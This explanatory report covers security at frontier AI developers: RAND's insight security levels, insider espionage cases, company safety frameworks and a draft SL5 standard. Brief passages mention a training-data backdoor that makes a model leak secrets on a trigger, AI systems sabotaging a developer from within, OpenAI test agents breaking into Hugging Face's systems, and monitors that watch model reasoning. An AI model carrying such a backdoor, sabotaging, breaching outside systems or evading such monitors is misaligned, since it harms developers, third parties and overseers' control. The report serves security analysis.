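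Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind most modern language models, is their example of a valuable idea compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. A complete training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to leak in conversation, but a thief with network access could still steal it in an afternoon.

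Spying methods that are far too slow for stealing weights also become useful when the target is an idea. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of a crisp packet vibrating with the sound. Simpler methods work too. In a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, testers who tried to read sensitive information from screens and desks succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes.

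### RAND's study of algorithmic insights

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten experts attended in person and ten others filled in worksheets separately. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The participants rated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, and how well each security measure worked. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings and found where a draft level was too weak or too strict. They searched published sources for real cases, then asked the participants and people attending the Frontier Model Forum to correct the draft.

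Nearly all the participants were security specialists, including three in human intelligence (spying through people). Only one was an expert in AI research and one in AI safety, so the group was better placed to judge attacks than to judge how the defences would affect researchers' daily work. According to the methods chapter, the experts answered yes or no for each attack and the researchers converted the totals to a scale from 1 to 5, but a later chapter describes direct ratings on that scale. If the methods chapter is right, a high score means that most experts thought an attack feasible, whereas the scores in RAND's 2024 study of weights were estimates of how often an attack would succeed.

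The result is a list of 44 attack vectors, in the same nine categories as the 2024 list. The researchers count 38 as inherited and six as new:

- **Elicitation.** A spy draws out information in a friendly conversation, and the target never realises what is happening.
- **Former employees.** People take what they know to their next job, sometimes without recognising it as secret.
- **Surveillance from outside.** Someone photographs a whiteboard through a window or points a directional microphone at the building.
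- **Surveillance from inside.** Someone hides a camera or microphone where staff discuss their work.
- **Shoulder surfing.** Someone reads a screen in an open office, on a train or at a conference.
- **Poisoned training data.** An attacker plants examples that make a later model copy secrets to a less secure place when it meets a trigger.

The emphasis shifts from ordinary computer intrusion towards surveillance between the first list and the second. The four intrusion categories (running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking access controls and bypassing them) shrink from 15 vectors to 10, while the category that contains most kinds of surveillance grows from three to nine.

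The participants rated human intelligence, and weaknesses in the defender's own staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every class of attacker. Even amateurs can exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, trick staff, and tamper with the public software that developers use. These attacks take little skill because they rely on the defender's mistakes. But some human intelligence operations, such as planting a trained candidate in a company, still require a state, as RAND's 2024 scores indicated.

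### From ISL1 to ISL5

Each insight security level includes the controls of the matching level for weights, because someone who steals the weights can work out some of the methods used to create them. The table lists the main controls that each level adds.

| Level | Access and documents | Staff | Devices and buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Internal test models stay off the public internet | Non-disclosure agreements explicitly cover insights | Macros off by default; software watches key devices for intruders |
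| ISL2 | Teams share sensitive research only with those who need it; no secrets over insecure channels | Opsec training, exit procedures for leavers, protection for whistleblowers | Encrypted disks; central management of phones; secure disposal of paper and hardware |
| ISL3 | Formal sensitivity labels and compartments; privileged access only when a task requires it | Screening of new hires, spot checks, monitoring for unusual behaviour | No personal devices or removable drives for AI research; clear desks; protection against spying through windows |
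| ISL4 | Encryption separates compartments; two people must be present for the most sensitive insights | Travel rules, reporting of relationships, compulsory holidays, review of publications | No outside devices or wireless internet in secure areas; soundproof and radio-shielded rooms |
| ISL5 | Nobody belongs to more than one top compartment | Government clearance or an equivalent check; no remote work; possibly living quarters on site | The highest tier of physical protection; separate suppliers for each compartment |

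ISL1 and ISL2 impose little burden, and the researchers think many developers may already have the measures in place. ISL3 starts to slow people down, but working under it is still similar to working at a defence contractor. At ISL4, security measures affect employees' private lives, and at ISL5, security takes priority even when systems are down and an exception would fix them. The participants agreed about compartmentalisation, staff security and the two lowest levels. They disagreed about physical protection. Experts from intelligence agencies mostly considered it essential against states, while some cybersecurity specialists thought it poor value. Participants also disagreed about whether the benefits of the high levels justify the loss of productivity, although hardly anyone disputed that the loss would be large.

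The study therefore supports giving opsec equal rank more than it supports making it equally strict. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2 if it thinks the weights are the more likely target. Strict protection of ideas restricts nearly everyone who works on them, while guarding a server inconveniences only the people who need it. Strict secrecy also has drawbacks for open research and for employees who want to raise concerns. But a stolen idea can improve every later model the thief trains, so a company that chooses the lower level for its insights risks a lasting loss if it is wrong.

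### Dividing what people know

Compartmentalisation is the central principle of RAND's insight levels. At ISL2, teams habitually avoid posting results where the whole company can read them. At ISL3, the company documents its compartments, gives each a codeword and a list of authorised people, and has the login system enforce the list. Software monitors for information moving between compartments. At ISL4, the operating system prevents even an administrator in one compartment from opening files in another, so a planted employee would see only one part of the work.

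Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows a training method has an independent 1% chance of leaking it in a given year. If 200 people know it, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If only 20 know it, the chance falls to 18%. If the company also divides the method into two halves, each known to ten people, the chance that both halves leak is below 1%. The last figure assumes that half a method is worthless, which is often untrue, and that the same spy doesn't recruit someone in each group. Dividing knowledge can also hinder research, because good ideas often come from combining two lines of work. RAND considers the ISL5 ban on belonging to two top compartments particularly hard for AI research.

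Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company stored most of its code in a single shared repository, so anyone with access could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their job. They said it had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. Three of the people said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, such as the isolated environments where researchers test new models, and that employees often modified these tools without a security check. Some staff had raised concerns with senior leaders and the board, and came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors.

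OpenAI disputes part of this account. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain all its code, critical details of its models or the weights. It also said that it has restricted access to sensitive work, which one of the sources confirmed, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One person said that in August 2026 an executive, Thibault Sottiaux, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. Because the accusers are unnamed and OpenAI has an interest in defending itself, an outsider can't tell how much a typical engineer could read then or can read now. The two accounts could both be true if the company moved its most sensitive work after the complaints.

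The old repository's one accidental defence was that it was dense and hard to understand, but AI agents can now search that much material quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a related problem, in which a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may reproduce a secret method for an employee who isn't allowed to open the original file. A company that divides its staff into compartments therefore has to divide its AI tools in the same way, or the tools will pass information between compartments.

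### Vetting, travel and insider-threat programmes

The case of Linwei Ding shows what a trusted employee can steal without accessing any model weights. Google hired him in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres, and in January 2026 a federal jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to the Department of Justice, the trial evidence showed that he intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government by helping to develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips. He had also applied to a Chinese government talent plan. Each theft count carries up to 10 years in prison and each espionage count up to 15.

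Prosecutors said in the 2024 indictment that Ding copied material from Google's files into the Notes application on his computer, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to his own cloud account, according to ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*. He took more than 500 files this way. According to HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies*, the uploads began on 21 May 2022, and a Chinese company recruited him as its chief technology officer the following month. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google entrance to make him appear to be at work. Google noticed an upload and confronted him only in December 2023, about a year and a half after the first. He said he had only wanted evidence of his work, and within days he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing.

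Vetting Ding when he was hired in 2019 would probably not have prevented this. Nothing in the prosecutors' account suggests that he was anyone's agent then, and the job offer came three years later. A candidate sent by an intelligence agency is even harder to catch, because the agency can give him a clean record. Screening mainly finds people with known debts, false credentials or undisclosed ties, so companies need to repeat it and combine it with other measures.

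An insider-threat programme monitors employees for changes after they join. Software learns what is normal for each employee and alerts the security team to unusual activity, such as opening many documents at night. In Ding's case, a control on copying text between applications might have interrupted the transfer to Notes, and comparing his badge scans with his login locations might have exposed his absence. ISL3 includes the copying control and the behavioural monitoring. ISL4 adds compulsory holidays and canary traps. During a compulsory holiday, a colleague takes over the employee's work and may notice something odd. In a canary trap, the company gives each group a slightly different piece of false information so that it can tell which group a leak came from. All of these measures produce false alarms, and researchers at a frontier developer do unusual things every day for good reasons.

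Travel rules protect staff when they are away from the company's own security. Officials in some countries search visitors' devices at the airport, and capable intelligence services can access a laptop left in a hotel room, so a company can lend travellers laptops with no research on them. At conferences, the main risk is conversation, because people in the field like to discuss their work and a stranger who asks a good technical question seems like a colleague. Training helps staff recognise elicitation, but only if the company has told them which details are secret. Publication review checks papers, slides and social media posts for those details, and a reviewer with an opsec role would also check what a rival could infer from the material.

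Sweeps for listening devices protect the rooms where staff speak most freely. A radio detector can find a microphone that transmits, but a recorder that only stores sound emits little for it to detect, so someone also has to search the room by hand. In 2025 Anthropic announced plans to sweep its offices, and NBC Los Angeles reported that the company also planned several clearance levels for staff, permissions tied to each role, and training on insider risk.

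### The recorder in the conference room

In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. The Department of Justice press release *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) summarises the criminal complaint. On about 30 September, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. The company concluded that the device had been there since about 28 September.

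OpenAI and the prosecutors both say that Alfozan planted the recorder, but no court has found that he did. On 19 October, a judge ordered him held as a flight risk. *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reported in late November that he had pleaded not guilty and was free on a $1 million bond, and that the trial was likely to begin in January. The room had the same weaknesses whoever hid the recorder, so the five steps of the opsec process apply whatever the verdict.

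According to the complaint, meetings in the room often covered proprietary research, product plans, technical progress and dealings with governments. An opsec team would narrow these topics to the critical information, meaning the few facts a listener could use, such as which research direction the company had chosen for its next large training run.

Alfozan had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and was not authorized to attend meetings in the room. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* quotes a court filing in which prosecutors suggest that he may have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. They allege that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for an AI venture. The complaint does not allege spying, and his attorney denied any foreign plot, according to the Los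 Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). The motive matters less to whoever protects the room than to the court, because a future competitor and a foreign intelligence service would want to hear the same meetings.

**Vulnerabilities.** Investigators allege that before 28 September Alfozan used a productivity tool to ask about building addresses, meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars, the whereabouts of senior leaders, and meetings with outside partners. These details come from the official account reproduced in The Tribune's *FBI arrests Saudi National for allegedly installing hidden audio recorder at OpenAI*. An employee might ask any one of these questions for an innocent reason, but someone with all the answers could work out which room to bug and when. The television offered a hiding place and a power supply. The room had no camera,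 according to an Associated Press story in Mint, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, so investigators had to rely on nearby footage that showed Alfozan close to the room on several dates.

A recorder that works for two days in such a room could capture several hours of the company's most sensitive talk. OpenAI said it had no indication that the employee had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data, but that statement doesn't cover what people said aloud. If the complaint is right, making such a device also takes no great resources. It describes someone asking a chatbot, between 24 and 30 September, how to build, hide and remotely access an audio recorder, using an account associated with Alfozan's wife but sharing identifiers with his own.

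After the discovery, OpenAI installed a camera in the room. According to the complaint, it filmed Alfozan on 5 October entering and apparently looking behind the television. Around the same date, security staff found a similar recorder in an unattended bag that also held his wallet and identification. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had evidence he planned to place more recorders. Blocked USB ports, regular sweeps and a door that opens only for people on the meeting list would all have made the room harder to bug, and would cost very little compared with a training cluster.

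The productivity tool is harder to fix, because employees need to find rooms and colleagues. A company could hide executives' calendars and meetings with outside partners from staff who have no part in them. The tool could also alert the security team when someone repeatedly asks about rooms they aren't allowed to enter, but the team would then have to investigate many employees who were only looking for a free room.

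## Letting developers set their own requirements

Supporters of company-set standards want each frontier developer to write and publish its own security requirements, in a policy known as a frontier safety framework, and to tighten them as its models become more dangerous. They think most security questions at a developer depend on details that the company can find out far more easily than an outsider can. For example, whether it is worth hiding an executive's calendar depends on who uses it and why. The leading developers already set requirements this way. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

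### Why a developer might know best

A rule written for another industry can require the wrong controls, such as conventional traffic inspection inside a training cluster. The engineers who built the cluster know which connections it needs and therefore which ones they can cut.

Developers can also revise their requirements quickly, whereas legislatures and standards bodies seldom act within a year. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy in under three years, up to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. One night in August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the highest level of hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused the work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

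A company can also match its security to what each model can do, and avoid spending heavily to protect a model that would be of little use to a thief. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic dropped a promise to protect its existing models against distillation because they had not yet reached potentially harmful capabilities.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that good practice spreads between companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices had persuaded them to join. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It probably works less well for security than for practices outsiders can see, because a job candidate can read a published risk report but can't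 tell how well a company guards its model weights.

### From capability to security

A framework starts from capability thresholds, which describe things a model could do that would make its theft or misuse much more harmful, such as helping a person with a basic science degree to make a biological weapon. The company tests its new models against these thresholds. If a model reaches one, or the testers can't show that it falls short, the company has to meet a stricter security standard, and it stops or restricts work on the model until it does. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

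A developer can test a model only once it exists, and a thief could steal the weights before the tests are finished. Developers therefore have to tighten security when they suspect a model needs it, before tests confirm that it does. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and OpenAI did it with Astra.

The tests have also become less conclusive. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and involved "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

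Under the July 2026 version of that threshold, Anthropic has to decide whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. If they could not, it asks whether the pace of AI progress has doubled or soon will, and whether automation could plausibly account for much of the change. At double the pace, one year brings as much progress as two years normally would. Suppose computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year. Effective computing power then grows ninefold, and a doubled pace would multiply it by 9 × 9, or 81. To apply this second test, someone has to estimate how fast the field would have moved without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

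### ASL-3 and the insiders it left out

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Its 2025 policy required the ASL-3 Security Standard for models that could help people with basic training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher.

In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding outline of the controls it planned. An engineer who needed the weights would have to confirm the request on a hardware security device, give a reason and get another employee's approval. The engineer would receive temporary permission, no broader than the job required. Nobody would have permanent high-level access, and researchers would get tools that worked without opening the weights. Staff computers would run only approved software. The security team would also plant decoys, including fake model weights, to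 expose any intruder who opened one.

Many of these controls resemble RAND's SL3 list. When Anthropic activated the standard in May 2025, it reported more than 100 controls, including early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights.

ASL-3 was meant to stop criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and state programmes that attack many targets with known techniques. It excluded states that targeted Anthropic specifically and the few non-state groups with comparable resources. Anthropic argued that the models in question would not add much to what these excluded attackers could already do.

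On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated the standard, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders". It defines these as anyone who has access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request it for a limited time. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders under a state's control. After the change, Anthropic no longer claimed that ASL-3 would stop the employees best placed to steal a model. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so the two standards are not equivalent despite their similar names.

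Anthropic gave two reasons. First, the kind of weapons disaster it feared would require many people to have an unguarded model, and they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that reliably defeats the safeguards) than through theft. Second, the danger from automated research came mainly from AI systems that might sabotage the company from within, which they could do without anyone stealing weights.

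The second reason is sound for sabotage. The first has a gap, because one employee could give a great many people an unguarded model by posting the weights online. Anthropic would presumably reply that only a few employees could do this and hardly any would want to. That may be true, but it relies on the company's estimate of its employees' loyalty, which it has a strong incentive to make generous. Despite the exclusion, Anthropic still planned an insider-threat programme and red-team exercises that simulated a dishonest employee, but it stopped promising that these controls would be enough.

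### What version 3 changed

The insider exclusion narrowed one standard, but in February 2026 Anthropic changed its commitments across the whole policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table shows how the two differ on security in the policy's July version.

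| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep the ASL-3 protections or improve on them | Precautions against opportunistic theft of weights |
| Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new types | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of misuse | Security roughly equal to RAND's SL4 |
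| Automates AI research or doubles the pace of progress | Research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers; logs of all critical development work, which AI searches for threats | Roughly SL4, plus controls on insiders up to and including the chief executive |

Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations in the right-hand column "unilaterally" because of a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

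Anthropic also stopped writing lists of required controls for future models because it had found them too rigid. It now says a developer should make a strong argument that particular attackers would fail. This resembles RAND's view that a security level describes a result. But an argument is harder for an outsider to check than a list, and Anthropic concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a strong one.

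Two promises to delay remain. If Anthropic is about to develop a model that crosses the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay until it can make the strong argument. It will also delay if all the competitors with such models have convincing safeguards and its own are weaker. Neither condition is likely to apply often. The first requires a clear lead, and Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's view that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. The second requires good evidence about every competitor's defences, which companies keep secret. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

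On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in an amendment to its share prospectus that it had met the policy's research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on its current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

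The policy only recommends SL4 at this threshold. Anthropic's own obligations are the research projects, the logs, and outside review of any significantly redacted risk report on such a model. That month Anthropic went further than the table above required and postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better.

### How the three frameworks compare

Two other frameworks use the same basic mechanism. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3, September 2025) defines "critical capability levels" and recommends a RAND security level for each. The table compares these versions with version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework.

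| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities that trigger security measures | Chemical and biological weapons; automated AI research | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research |
| Security standard | ASL-3 or better; SL4 as a recommendation only | A list of controls at High; unspecified at Critical | About SL2 for most capabilities, SL3 for speeding up AI research and SL4 for automating it, all as recommendations |
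| Attackers | ASL-3 covers criminals, corporate spies and untargeted state attacks, but not targeted state attacks or insiders with access to the weights | Not tied to a RAND class | Those that the matching RAND level should stop |
| If the standard is not met | Delay in the two cases described above | At Critical, halt development until a standard exists | Internal review before release and, for AI research abilities, before large-scale internal use |
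| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule it | Internal governance councils |

The same ability can therefore call for different protection depending on who trains the model. Google DeepMind recommends about SL2 for a model that gives serious help with weapons, which, like ASL-3, does not cover insider threats. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both recommend roughly SL4 for a model that can fully automate AI research, but neither commits to providing it.

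All three companies make the final decision internally. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, decide and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that rivals are already creating, the board and the trust must both approve it. Outside reviewers may publish their criticisms but cannot veto the decision.

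### OpenAI's conditions for Astra

Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, was the first model to reach the top level, Critical, of its developer's own cyber scale. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance.

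*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of version 2, points out that the High thresholds trigger security controls but that the company had yet to specify its response to the Critical ones. Version 2 instead required OpenAI to halt development of a model that reached a Critical threshold until there was a standard for securing it.

OpenAI therefore had to write the conditions as it developed Astra. Help Net Security lists isolated testing environments, restrictions on the networks and tools the model could use, sandboxed execution (running its code in a sealed-off area), better protection and encryption of the weights, and more monitoring. Work that did not meet the conditions stopped. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, as saying the teams would have to wait "as long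 as it takes to get there".

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI gave a second reason for urgency in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. During a July test that did not involve Astra, its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes the monitoring OpenAI then introduced. Classifiers flag suspicious activity and pass it to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, reasoning and tool use. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes. Work on Astra remained on hold until the teams had moved it to systems that met the new requirements. The monitoring uses about 20% extra computing power, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

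Most of these conditions are meant to contain the model, while RAND's levels address theft of its weights. Some measures can help with both. A network that Astra cannot use to reach the internet is also harder for an intruder to use, and monitoring that catches an agent misusing a password may catch a person doing the same. But a state that has planted an employee with permission to handle the weights would get past most of the list. The list also doesn't specify which attackers the measures should defeat, so an outsider can't tell whether OpenAI considers the weights safe from criminals, states or neither.

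On 1 September, in its post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI formally classed the model as Critical. Two days later it began releasing the model, limiting the full cyber abilities to a small group. The episode gives some support to both sides. The mechanism stopped valuable work at a company under intense commercial pressure. But OpenAI wrote the security requirements, judged when the model met them and released it, all within about four weeks of its first warning.

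### What the companies share

The Frontier Model Forum, to which all three developers belong, partly addresses the problem of standards that differ between companies. Its members share what they have learned, and it publishes recommendations on subjects such as encryption and outside testers. In March 2025 it announced an agreement under which members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This helps because an attacker who fails at one company is likely to try the same method on the next.

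The Forum's recommendations are voluntary, and members have reasons not to report their weaknesses. Reporting one tells a company's closest rivals where it is vulnerable, and the company may worry that they will use the news to win customers or staff. Shared practice can therefore help developers improve their security if they want to, but it puts little pressure on them to do so.

### A bar the company can move

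A developer that sets its own requirements can also relax them when they become expensive, and the pressure to do so is greatest when a rival is about to release a better model. This can happen without bad faith, because the executives who decide whether a threshold has been crossed are also responsible for revenue, and thresholds are vague enough for honest people to interpret them in the company's favor.

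Anthropic has made several changes that fit this worry, and much of the evidence comes from its own change logs. The company once finished a round of tests three days late under a rule that required them every three months. It disclosed the lapse and lengthened the interval to six months. Its explanation, that the shorter interval led to rushed testing, is plausible.

Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. Under the February wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert support. Now it must be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic says the new wording matches the danger more closely, and it may, but the threshold looks higher too. The company has also changed its definition of the research threshold twice since February 2026, and admits that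 this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

All three companies also allow themselves to adjust their requirements in response to competitors. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may do so if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. If each company waits for the others, none of them might ever reach the higher security levels.

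Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed version 3 of Anthropic's policy among the company's failings because it gave up the unilateral commitment to slow down or stop. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes Amodei's reply, a list of choices that had lost the company money or goodwill, such as delaying its Mythos model. thezvi accepts that the choices hurt the company, but thinks other considerations forced several of them.

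The companies' better reply is that they face a collective action problem. This argument has force for decisions to pause training, but it is weaker for security, because a developer that protects its weights and methods also protects its own lead. It may need its rivals' agreement only for the last and most expensive security measures, which slow research and mostly protect people outside the company.

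Publishing a policy makes it somewhat harder for a developer to weaken it unnoticed. Anyone can compare two versions of Anthropic's policy, as Calvin did, and staff can report suspected breaches anonymously. The company also sets security and safety goals with deadlines and publishes the results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records, for example, that in October 2026 it completed a goal on testing its safeguards, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose that goal and assessed its own performance, and it describes such goals as public targets instead of hard commitments.

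Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI now argues that company-set standards are enough. Anthropic writes that its industry recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided which developers had to make a safety argument and whether it was good enough. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI calls on governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. Both companies would keep their own frameworks in the meantime.

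## Preparing now for attack by a state

None of the three frameworks commits a developer to stopping a leading state that has made the company a top target. Some security specialists think the leading developers will need to do this within a few years and should already be building the defences, mainly because these take a long time to put in place. A shielded data centre takes years to plan and build, chip makers settle a chip's security features long before they sell it, and properly vetting several hundred employees is slow. A developer that waits until it has a model valuable enough to draw a state's best effort will have to keep that model in buildings and on chips that weren't designed to withstand such an attack.

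Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, contrasts these lead times with AI models, which advance in months. Arnold thinks that the United States should treat AI companies as strategic national assets, and that requiring them to disclose their safety plans is not enough. RAND warned in 2024 that, if AI advanced quickly, adequate security would require far more investment than companies were on course to make, and that this investment would have to start immediately.

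*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by considering arms control. Two countries that agree to limit what their AI systems may do can monitor each other's systems only if they know where every copy runs. The weights therefore have to stay in a few data centres, with security strong enough to stop even an insider from taking a copy elsewhere, and each country has to be able to verify that the other meets these conditions.

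Developers are far from ready for an attack by a state. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that a company could put in place within six to 12 months. SL3 is two levels below the one needed to withstand a state's top-priority operation. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times has reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below SL3. The report relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not confirm it.

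### The draft standard

The most detailed plan for SL5 is the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, version 0.1 of March 2026. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, which has about 100 technical contributors from AI developers, government and data-centre companies. The acknowledgments include the head of information security at OpenAI, the deputy head of information security at Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), though being listed doesn't imply endorsement.

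The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to. It calls this optionality. A developer would do the slow work in advance, such as choosing a site and ordering suitable chips, and put off the rules that hamper daily research until it needed them. The first version therefore covers only measures with long lead times.

Even this timetable may be too slow. The SL5 Task Force writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that developers on their present path will probably not reach SL5 before AI systems automate AI research. Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for automated research more than a year before the timetable's earliest target date.

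That threshold matters because Thiergart and colleagues are considering an attack on a company close to fully automating AI research. They argue that such a company's best model is worth more for doing research internally than for serving customers. A rival state would want to copy the model or, failing that, stop the company from using it. This attacker belongs to OC5, RAND's highest class of attacker.

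Because of this expectation, the protected network has no connection to any outside network, so a model kept there can't serve the public. To adopt the draft, a company that depends on selling access to its best model would have to give up that income or keep a second copy somewhere less secure, which would defeat the purpose. Each company decides which models are dangerous enough to be "covered models" and so need this protection, with the same freedom it has in its own safety framework.

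The draft is a control overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Each entry reproduces the original control, fills in the blanks that NIST leaves for the user, and adds guidance for AI. For example, one NIST control requires an organisation to use varied technologies for certain components, but lets it choose the components. Thiergart and colleagues specify the encryption devices at the edge of each site, and require at least two from different makers. A company that already follows SP 800-53 can quickly see what it would have to change.

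| Family of controls | Number | Main additions for SL5 |
|---|---|---|
| System and communications protection | 11 | Isolated enclaves for the weights, a cap on outgoing data, encryption between chips and between sites |
| Supply chain risk management | 9 | Inventory of suppliers, inspection of parts, tamper protection for chips |
| System and services acquisition | 5 | Security features in chip contracts, shielded racks |
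| System and information integrity | 5 | Signed code and firmware, defences against poisoned data |
| Access control | 4 | Two people for operations on the weights, quarantine for incoming data |
| Physical and environmental protection | 3 | Escorts, interlocking doors, protection against emanations |
| Personnel security | 3 | Five levels of vetting, with matching agreements |
| Configuration management | 1 | Only approved software beside the weights |
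| Identification and authentication | 1 | Chips that prove their identity before exchanging data |
| Program management | 1 | An insider-threat programme |

These 43 controls are far from a complete standard. Later versions will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information. The controls are also uneven, since ten consist mostly of an instruction to follow NIST's separate supply-chain guidance, while those on the network and the chips contain a good deal of new design.

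### The chip and the enclave

In this design, encrypted weights are decrypted only inside the AI chip. In an ordinary server, a general-purpose processor, the host, controls the AI chip and can read its memory. Thiergart and colleagues propose that the chip control access to its own memory instead. The chip receives encrypted data and blocks the host from the memory holding it before decrypting the data and computing. It then encrypts the results before restoring the host's access. The chips also encrypt the data they send one another and reject any program or firmware without a valid signature. They also need protection against physical tampering, and might respond to it by erasing sensitive data.

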